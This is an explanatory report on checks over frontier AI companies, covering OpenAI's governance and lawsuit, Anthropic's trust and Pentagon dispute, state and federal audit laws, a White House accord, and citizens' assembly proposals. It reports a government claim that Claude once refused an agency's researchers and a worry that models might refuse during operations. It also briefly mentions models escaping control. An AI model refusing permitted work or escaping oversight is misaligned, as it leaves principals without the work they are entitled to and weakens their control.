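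On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

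The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its purpose. The plaintiff also had a rival AI company, which made him an awkward defender of the public's interest, and OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this. The trial was still useful because it forced Altman and the people who had dismissed him to explain their actions under oath.

| Check on OpenAI's leaders | Who can use it | Who can remove or weaken it | Has it worked against them? |
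|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Charter | OpenAI's own boards | The same boards | No known case |
| Nonprofit board in 2023 | A majority of its directors | In practice, staff and investors who could leave | For five days |
| Foundation board since 2025 | A majority of its directors | The same directors, after notice to California | No known case |
| Safety and Security Committee | Its members | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | No known case |
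| State attorneys general | Two elected officials | Voters and lawmakers in two states | Yes, in May 2025 |
| Private lawsuit | A donor who sues in time | Courts and lawmakers | No, unless an appeal succeeds |

The attorneys general succeeded where the board had failed because OpenAI needed their approval for a deal and could not get it elsewhere. Employees could take their skills to Microsoft, but moving there would not have produced a statement from Delaware that it had no objection. The states will have less leverage when OpenAI is not asking them for anything. California also had reasons to be accommodating. Its agreement with OpenAI mentions thousands of jobs and commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. The Delaware attorney general represents all of humanity in this matter, but only the voters of her state, which has about one million people, can remove her.

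### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, chose a different arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of its directors. Anthropic said in September 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, one out of five at first and eventually a majority. The directors they have elected include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

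Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, most of whom help run the company they supervise. But the trust is easier to remove, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change it or take away its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

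Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust did not say how large a majority was needed to change the trust, and Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement with it. If the founders and employees who support the trust held 20% of the votes, they could block a change that needs 85% but not one that needs 75%. Without the thresholds and a list of who holds voting shares, an outsider can't tell whether the trust's supporters could block a change.

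Nobody knows how the trust would do in a crisis like OpenAI's, because there is no known case of it overruling Anthropic's leaders. Its trustees would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board, since Anthropic's staff and investors could also threaten to leave. The trustees might also lack the outside help that kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Anthropic has said that it can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but it has named no public official who could do so on behalf of everyone else.

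## Contracts, audits and a voluntary accord between governments and AI companies

A company's charter or trust is a weak limit on its leaders if nobody outside the company can enforce it. In 2026, American governments and AI companies tried to limit each other directly. Anthropic insisted on conditions in a military contract, Illinois passed a law that requires audits, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The contract dispute is unusual because the company was trying to restrain the state.

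### Two conditions in a military contract

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two sides then disagreed about how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

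After the talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain on 3 March 2026 under two separate laws, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Such a designation also lets the department order its other contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it, and the department asked some of them to certify that they had stopped.

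Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The table is based on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
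| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" compromises a security system | "Any person" manipulates or sabotages a product |
| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The government won by two judges to one |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The split is largely due to the different wording of the laws. The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic had shown no hostile intent, but the majority held that the law they were applying did not require any. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did require malicious intent. The government had evidence that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department said soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during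 an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also held that the department had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but that this did not change the outcome. The two courts worked from the same record but disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws does not explain why.

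On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion upheld in Washington remains in force, and the California injunction still blocks the other exclusion.

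### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but citizens cannot vote out Anthropic's directors. If each supplier set its own conditions, the limits on military surveillance would depend on which company had won the contract. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a system will work. On this view, Congress and the courts should decide what is permissible, and a company that disagrees can decline to sell.

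The argument for Anthropic starts with the claim that "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before software could read everyone's messages at little cost, and the government that wants to use the software is also the first to interpret the law. Fully autonomous weapons would replace people who might stall, as officers did in Seoul, so the company that supplies the AI might be one of the few parties whose cooperation the state still needs.

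Under both arguments, the department may buy from another supplier. They differ on whether it may also make other firms avoid a supplier that refused. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also concludes that the government could now use this law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. A company that risks only one contract may well stand by its conditions. If it also risks its sales to every firm that works for the military, it has much more reason to give in, and if it does, a check on the state disappears without anyone having voted to remove it.

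Even without such penalties, a supplier's refusal is a weak check, because the department needs only one willing supplier. If five suitable companies each independently have an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. The check is stronger when one company has something the others lack. In June 2026, three months after the designation, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was said to be using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking.

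Congress could settle the matter for every supplier. Transformer also reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced a bill to bar the department from using AI to spy on Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Such a law would answer the objection that a private firm was setting military policy, and it would still apply if the firm changed its mind or lost the contract. Until Congress passes one, the public can at least learn of the disagreement when a company refuses. If Anthropic had accepted the department's wording, few outsiders would have known that these uses were under discussion.

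### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

A statute can bind companies that never agreed to it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law's main requirements are that certain developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious safety incidents.

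SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees covered by the law can sue a company that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees. Luskin (2025) is critical of the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with giving employees a secure way to report concerns and making companies post notices of their rights.

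Illinois's SB 315 keeps most of this and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers' compliance. It is the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement from 1 January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

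The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of bribery, but an auditor still wants to be hired again. If it charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years, it risks losing $9 million in future fees if its first report is critical.

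The audit covers compliance with the law's safety section, which requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages risks from its own internal use. But the company chooses the thresholds, so a developer with lenient rules can pass every year, while one with strict rules can fail by missing a single step. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The requirement to publish and justify any material change within 30 days limits this somewhat.

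Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

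The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest companies the law covers have $500 million in annual revenue, so even for them $1 million is less than one day's revenue. Bad publicity, or a customer's worry about a critical report, would probably cost such a company more than the fine.

### Licensed auditors and a bar on state laws

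In early June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that dealt with some of these weaknesses. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but only from organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, the auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, and recommend changes if they were not. The draft did not force companies to follow the recommendations, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

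If the centre can withdraw an auditor's licence for careless work, the auditor has more to lose than a client. But licensing also gives the federal government influence over every audit. An administration that wanted to favour one company could license friendly auditors, much as Fidesz filled Hungary's supervisory bodies with people it trusted. An administration cannot do this under the Illinois system, because the companies choose their auditors.

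The federal audits came in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws about the development of AI models, the issue on which the two campaign networks had disagreed most sharply. Supporters wanted to start building federal oversight soon. Opponents feared that states would lose the power to strengthen their rules while Congress did nothing further. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

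On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A three-year bar enacted at the end of 2026 would have lasted through 2029, past the start of the Illinois audits. Lawyers could have argued for much of that time about whether a duty Illinois had already enacted was "new".

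The bill's sponsors now disagree. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill had not become law at the beginning of December. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so Trahan's version is more likely to pass. It would need a way to decide which of two laws is more protective, for instance if one state audits more often but another lets its auditors see more.

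### One page signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that tests whether the controls work, and an independent committee of its board to oversee both sets of findings.

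The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or which standards they should apply. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair, because a company can satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor who demands very little.

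Since then, Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force, created on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December its members met the companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. These dates make the promise easier to check, because a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is, but no official can fine a company that doesn't have one.

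Two of the signatories had already promised something more demanding. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An annual auditor mostly sees records the company has prepared, whereas an embedded evaluator might notice a new model when employees start using it. The pledge's value depends on which systems the evaluators can see, whether they can publish what they find, and whether the company can send them away. The White House's account of the December meeting covers auditors and board committees but doesn't mention embedded evaluators.

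### If an executive kept the best model for his friends

Suppose the chief executive of a leading developer has a model much stronger than any on sale. He tells the public nothing and lets a few allies use it: an investor, a party strategist and a senior official. They use it to plan takeovers and election campaigns. Forethought worries about this kind of exclusive access on a larger scale.

| Instrument | Could it reveal the arrangement? | Who would find out? | Who could act? |
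|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract | Only if it gives the department a right to know about unreleased models | The department | The department, as a customer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through an honest report, an employee or a thorough auditor | State officials, and later perhaps the public | The Illinois attorney general |
| White House Accord | Perhaps, if the auditor checks who uses each model | The board's committee | The board |
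| Embedded evaluators | Probably, if they can see internal use | The evaluators, and others if the terms allow it | The company, perhaps under public pressure |

Anthropic's two conditions would not help here, because they restrict what the customer does with Claude and leave the company free to decide who gets its other models. A government could instead ask for a clause requiring the supplier to disclose any model stronger than the one it sells. But only the government could enforce that clause, and in this example one of the allies is an official.

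The Illinois law would apply here because it defines deployment to include making a model available to any third party for use. Giving the model to the investor would count. The company would have to publish a report on the model, with its release date, intended uses and general restrictions, no later than the day the investor got access. If the executive kept quiet, the company would be breaking the law. But deployment does not include giving someone a model mainly to research, develop or evaluate it, so he could call his friends "early testers". An auditor would have to check the records of what they did to see whether that description was accurate.

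He could also hire his allies as advisers and call their work internal use. The company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Allies who used the model to win elections and outmanoeuvre rivals would be supervising it themselves and might never break a criminal law, so the company could truthfully report that it saw no catastrophic risk.

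Governments can be slow to learn that a company is using a model internally, even when nobody is plotting anything. Transformer quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic's staff had Mythos about a month before the US government knew of it. A month might be enough to gain a lasting advantage if the model were far ahead of its rivals.

An employee may be the most likely person to expose the arrangement, because employees have to run the model and give the allies their accounts. Illinois protects an employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a false label on a deployment, to the attorney general. But this protection covers only staff responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who managed the accounts would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If the executive had made the arrangement legal by hiring his friends, a safety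 employee would have no violation to report, and would need reason to believe that the arrangement posed a catastrophic risk to be protected.

The board's committee might learn the facts through the accord if the auditor examined who used the models. The accord's stated concerns are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways, so an auditor could complete the audit without examining how the executive's friends used the models. Directors who found out could try to dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but the accord would not require them to tell anyone outside the company.

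If the official among the allies were the president, neither the military customer nor the White House would have reason to complain. The Illinois attorney general would be in a better position, because the state's voters fill that office separately and no president can dismiss the attorney general. Even so, the likely result would be a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, and the law does not expressly empower the attorney general to make the company share the model or stop using it.

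A state could close much of this gap by requiring developers to report any internal model clearly stronger than their public ones, who can use it, and for what purpose. Forethought recommends this kind of disclosure. The recipients should include legislators from more than one party, because a single official who learned that an executive was sharing such a model with friends might ask for access too instead of reporting him.

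## Proposals to let citizens' assemblies decide on frontier AI

Company boards, officials and judges make most decisions about frontier AI, and the public often learns about them afterwards. Several writers want citizens' assemblies to make some of these decisions instead. One proposal from 2026 would let a global assembly set the pace of AI development. Another would let 100 Americans choose the rules for AI models that the federal government buys. AI companies have already asked members of the public how models should behave, but the companies decided what to do with the answers.

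### A global assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They had already called for global, democratic governance of AI in an article with Andrew Sorota (Landemore 2023).

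The new essay appeared on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress and Sam Altman agreed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because each company fears its rivals, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. American companies and officials cite China as their main reason for resisting binding rules.

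They compare both races to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Even a little doubt about its rivals can lead a company to race. In a hypothetical example, six companies each gain 10 if all of them slow down. A company that races gains 6 whatever the others do, and one that slows down while any other races gains nothing. Slowing down is better only if the chance that all five rivals will also slow down is above 60%. A company that thinks each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, puts that chance at 59%, so it races. If it thinks each rival is 95% likely to slow down, the chance is 77%, so it slows down.

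Landemore and Tang therefore want to give the competitors better grounds for trust, which requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do the verifying. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom a company brings in and who apply that company's risk thresholds, so the assembly would be the independent witness.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt, in which each company does best by slowing down if the others do. If a company could instead gain 12 by racing while the others slowed down, proof of their restraint would make racing more tempting. In that case, an assembly could help only if it learned of a breach early enough for the other companies to respond. Its members would also need engineers to tell them whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace.

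Governments might not trust a global citizens' assembly on frontier AI. In an assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. American officials could easily reject its judgement as foreign interference, and members from China might be afraid to contradict their government. A secret ballot would hide their votes but not what they said in discussion.

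Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which appeared in August, proposes building up to a global assembly in three stages. First, AI companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models would draft a statement of principles within months. People would then debate and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text. The United Nations would convene the global assembly.

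The first stage depends on the same companies that the September assembly is supposed to be independent of. Landemore accepts that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests having models from several companies draft the text together, so that their disagreements are recorded, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

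### A hundred citizens and three constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes an American council that would decide how models behave, but not how fast AI is developed. A representative group of 100 randomly selected people would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions like Claude's, and the government would buy only models whose developers had adopted one of them.

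The council would choose among existing draft constitutions instead of writing its own. Drafts could come from AI companies, research organisations, universities or any group of citizens with 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test how models behave under each constitution and warn the council about risks. If AI advanced so far that a constitution became inadequate, CAISI could call the members back and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

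Such a council might have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's military contract. If randomly chosen citizens had selected a constitution that ruled out domestic mass surveillance, that limit would have had some public authority. But the government would also write the purchasing rule, so it could exempt the armed forces.

In October 2026 Frazier interviewed Tang about these ideas for Lawfare. Frazier (2026) introduces the interview, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, by pointing out that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge particular proposals. The September polls on the pace of AI had this limit. An assembly could compare specific policies after hearing about the drawbacks of each.

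### What Anthropic asked a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because participants in a pilot had struggled with the task.

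Participants used Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, a third based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants could add their own after voting on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers later removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

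The votes revealed two opinion groups. The organisers ranked the statements by Polis's bridging score, the product of the estimated support in each group, and selected from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so every chosen statement had at least 72% estimated support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this kind of process is still a form of majority rule. Polis's scoring reduces this problem only for minorities whose votes place them in a group of their own.

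About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
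| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Reliance on social stereotypes, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| "Was the moon landing faked?" | Explained the evidence that it was real | Refused to answer |

The experiment showed that developers can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable, but it did not directly measure how well the model followed those rules. Participants also judged each principle separately, so they never decided what should happen when two conflict, which is the hardest political question. Nearly everyone can support both honesty and kindness, but people may disagree about which should come first when a model has to choose.

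The public's input had little effect on Anthropic's products. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues report in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the January 2026 constitution with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but not from Claude's millions of users.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it set aside

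OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All participants could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. For each of five to 20 prompts, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

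The 80% figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). In its review, OpenAI considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, a risk participants had no reason to think about when they judged single answers. The concern was sensible, but OpenAI never asked participants whether the risk would change their minds, or whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

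Meta has consulted more people. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality, and two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. Participants discussed the issues with each other, unlike those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies, but Meta still decided what to do with the results.

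### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for citizens to take part in international decisions about AI. It wants local assemblies and global deliberation to become a regular part of the UN's work on AI. The British group Connected by Data runs the campaign's interim secretariat, and the campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the organisation behind the Global Citizens' Assembly.

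The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Days earlier, its scientific panel of 40 researchers had published a first assessment of AI (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The Citizens' Track launched a white paper and held events in Geneva, then published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it ran workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies. So far it has built a network and put a proposal before the UN, but its published updates include no announcement of a UN commitment to give citizens a formal role.

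### Six levels of handing over a decision

Ovadya and colleagues compare such efforts by grading how far an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process. Their Democracy Levels run from 0, where the organisation decides alone, to 5, where the democratic process also controls when and how it is used. The ratings of Anthropic's and Meta's trials are theirs, and the other ratings here are based on their definitions.

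| Level | What the public process does | Trials and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which decides | Anthropic's 2023 trial, OpenAI's 2025 study, Meta's forums, Citizens' Track recommendations if the UN considers them |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand | None of these |
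| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Landemore and Tang's assembly, if companies or governments agreed beforehand to obey it |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that begin automatically under set conditions | Frazier's council, for federal purchases only |
| 5 | Also decides how and when to hold such processes | None of these |

Landemore and Tang's assembly would be at Level 1 without an agreement to obey its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews disputed posts, reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts but only Level 1 when it advises on general policy. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level does not by itself make a decision democratic.

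Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the organisation can legally or technically bind itself. A company that promises to obey an assembly but can withdraw the promise is less committed than Level 3 suggests. It also matters what citizens get to decide, since a company could give them full control over a chatbot's tone and still decide alone when to release a dangerous model.

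They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, people can't easily avoid its effects, and those effects are large enough to justify the cost. A decision about the pace of frontier AI meets all three conditions. Many rules about a chatbot's manners do not, because a dissatisfied user can often switch to another product. Yet the company trials have mostly asked about how models answer.

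### Who chooses the questions and experts

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its conclusions. Anthropic and its partner decided which statements were relevant, and OpenAI chose the prompts. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would write the briefing materials, and CAISI would vet them. An administration that wanted obedient models could use these materials to emphasise the danger of AI that refuses orders and say little about AI that obeys unlawful orders.

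Organisers would shape an assembly's result as much by leaving AI safety out as by including it. The *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the topic would not come up in most countries' assemblies unless the organisers raised it.

Publishing the materials helps outsiders detect bias. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and the code behind their constitution, so critics can recalculate the scores. It would help more to let members call their own witnesses and add topics, and to have competing groups draft the briefing. Frazier's signature route also lets the public submit drafts that neither companies nor officials chose. But if each signature cost $10 to collect, either of the AI campaign networks could submit a draft for $1 million, and electronic signatures from fake accounts might cost less.

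### Keeping up with the technology

Ireland held its abortion referendum 18 months after its citizens' assembly first met, while AI companies release new frontier models several times a year. An assembly that began by studying one model's capabilities might report after its successor was in use. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes need not be slow if governments and companies invest in better ones. The first stage of Landemore's proposal is meant to be quick, producing a draft in months, with slower deliberation afterwards.

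Assemblies can also make decisions before an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they set limits within which officials may act quickly, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. For example, members could decide in advance that a model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack must not go on general sale. Engineers could then test each new model in days, without calling the assembly back.

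DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some delay as an advantage, because it gives people time to reach a legitimate and safer decision. Whether delay protects the public depends on what companies may do in the meantime. They gain from a slow process if they can continue development until the assembly decides, but if they need approval to go above a set level of capability, they have a reason to supply information quickly. Ackerman's expiring emergency powers likewise make delay a disadvantage for the president.

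Deciding too early is also risky. The forum post gives the hypothetical example of a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that prioritized air pollution and left climate change for later. Politicians might have cited its verdict for decades. The two-year terms in Frazier's proposal would reduce this risk because each council could revise the previous one's choices.

### What would make a company obey

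Divya Siddarth directs the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run Anthropic's trial. Yet in *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) says public input is "not that helpful for constraints on power" because participants usually have no leverage. Input can still show that countries want different rules, or what people consider an unbiased answer. But the organisations in her examples asked for it voluntarily, so they could also ignore it.

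Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and violators' reputations would suffer. She also says that countries or companies that refused to join could lose access to shared safety research and to favourable deals for chips and computing power. This threat would work against a small country that needs chips, but it is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. It also requires the countries that control supplies to enforce the assembly's principles.

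An assembly's verdict could help people coordinate, as the vote in Seoul did. If employees, customers and governments each suspected a company of breaking an agreed limit, they would all learn at once that a trusted body had found a breach. They could then act together, provided the company still needed their work, money or permission.

Frazier's council has a more definite source of leverage, but the amount depends on how much a company earns from the government. Suppose a company gets 5% of its revenue from federal contracts. It would adopt a constitution that cost it 3% of its revenue in other sales and reject one that cost it 8%. Frazier expects private customers to prefer approved models too, which would make refusing more expensive. But he leaves companies free to sell models with other rules elsewhere, so a company could make one version for the government and keep its usual practices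 for everyone else.

One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan to give the public governing ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. Shareholders with enough votes can replace directors, so the public could enforce its decisions directly. But somebody would first have to persuade or compel the current owners to give up control, and whoever voted the public's shares would become an attractive target for capture.

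### Citizens who belong to something

Some political scientists object that an assembly's decisions lack the lasting support that unions, churches, parties and movements give. They argue that people form political views as members of these groups, and that a group that loses a vote accepts the result partly because it expects to bargain again and may win next time. An assembly's members go home after a few weekends, and no organised group has to defend what they decided.

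David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes an alternative to choosing participants by lottery. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about ten years over an algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant in the United States. They never fully agreed, but they reached a compromise that most could accept. The same groups met repeatedly, and each had something to lose. A lottery would probably have picked few people who knew what it was like to wait for a kidney.

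Ovadya and colleagues treat deliberative processes as an addition to existing political structures. Ireland's experience supports this view, because activists and parties contributed much to legalising abortion both before and after its assembly on the issue. An AI assembly could similarly hear from unions, parents and developers, then send its proposal to a legislature or a referendum. This would give organised groups a reason to support the result, but it would also take more time and give wealthy donors more chances to intervene.

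The design choices in the table each help with at least one objection, but most of them have a cost.

| Design choice | Objection it addresses | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
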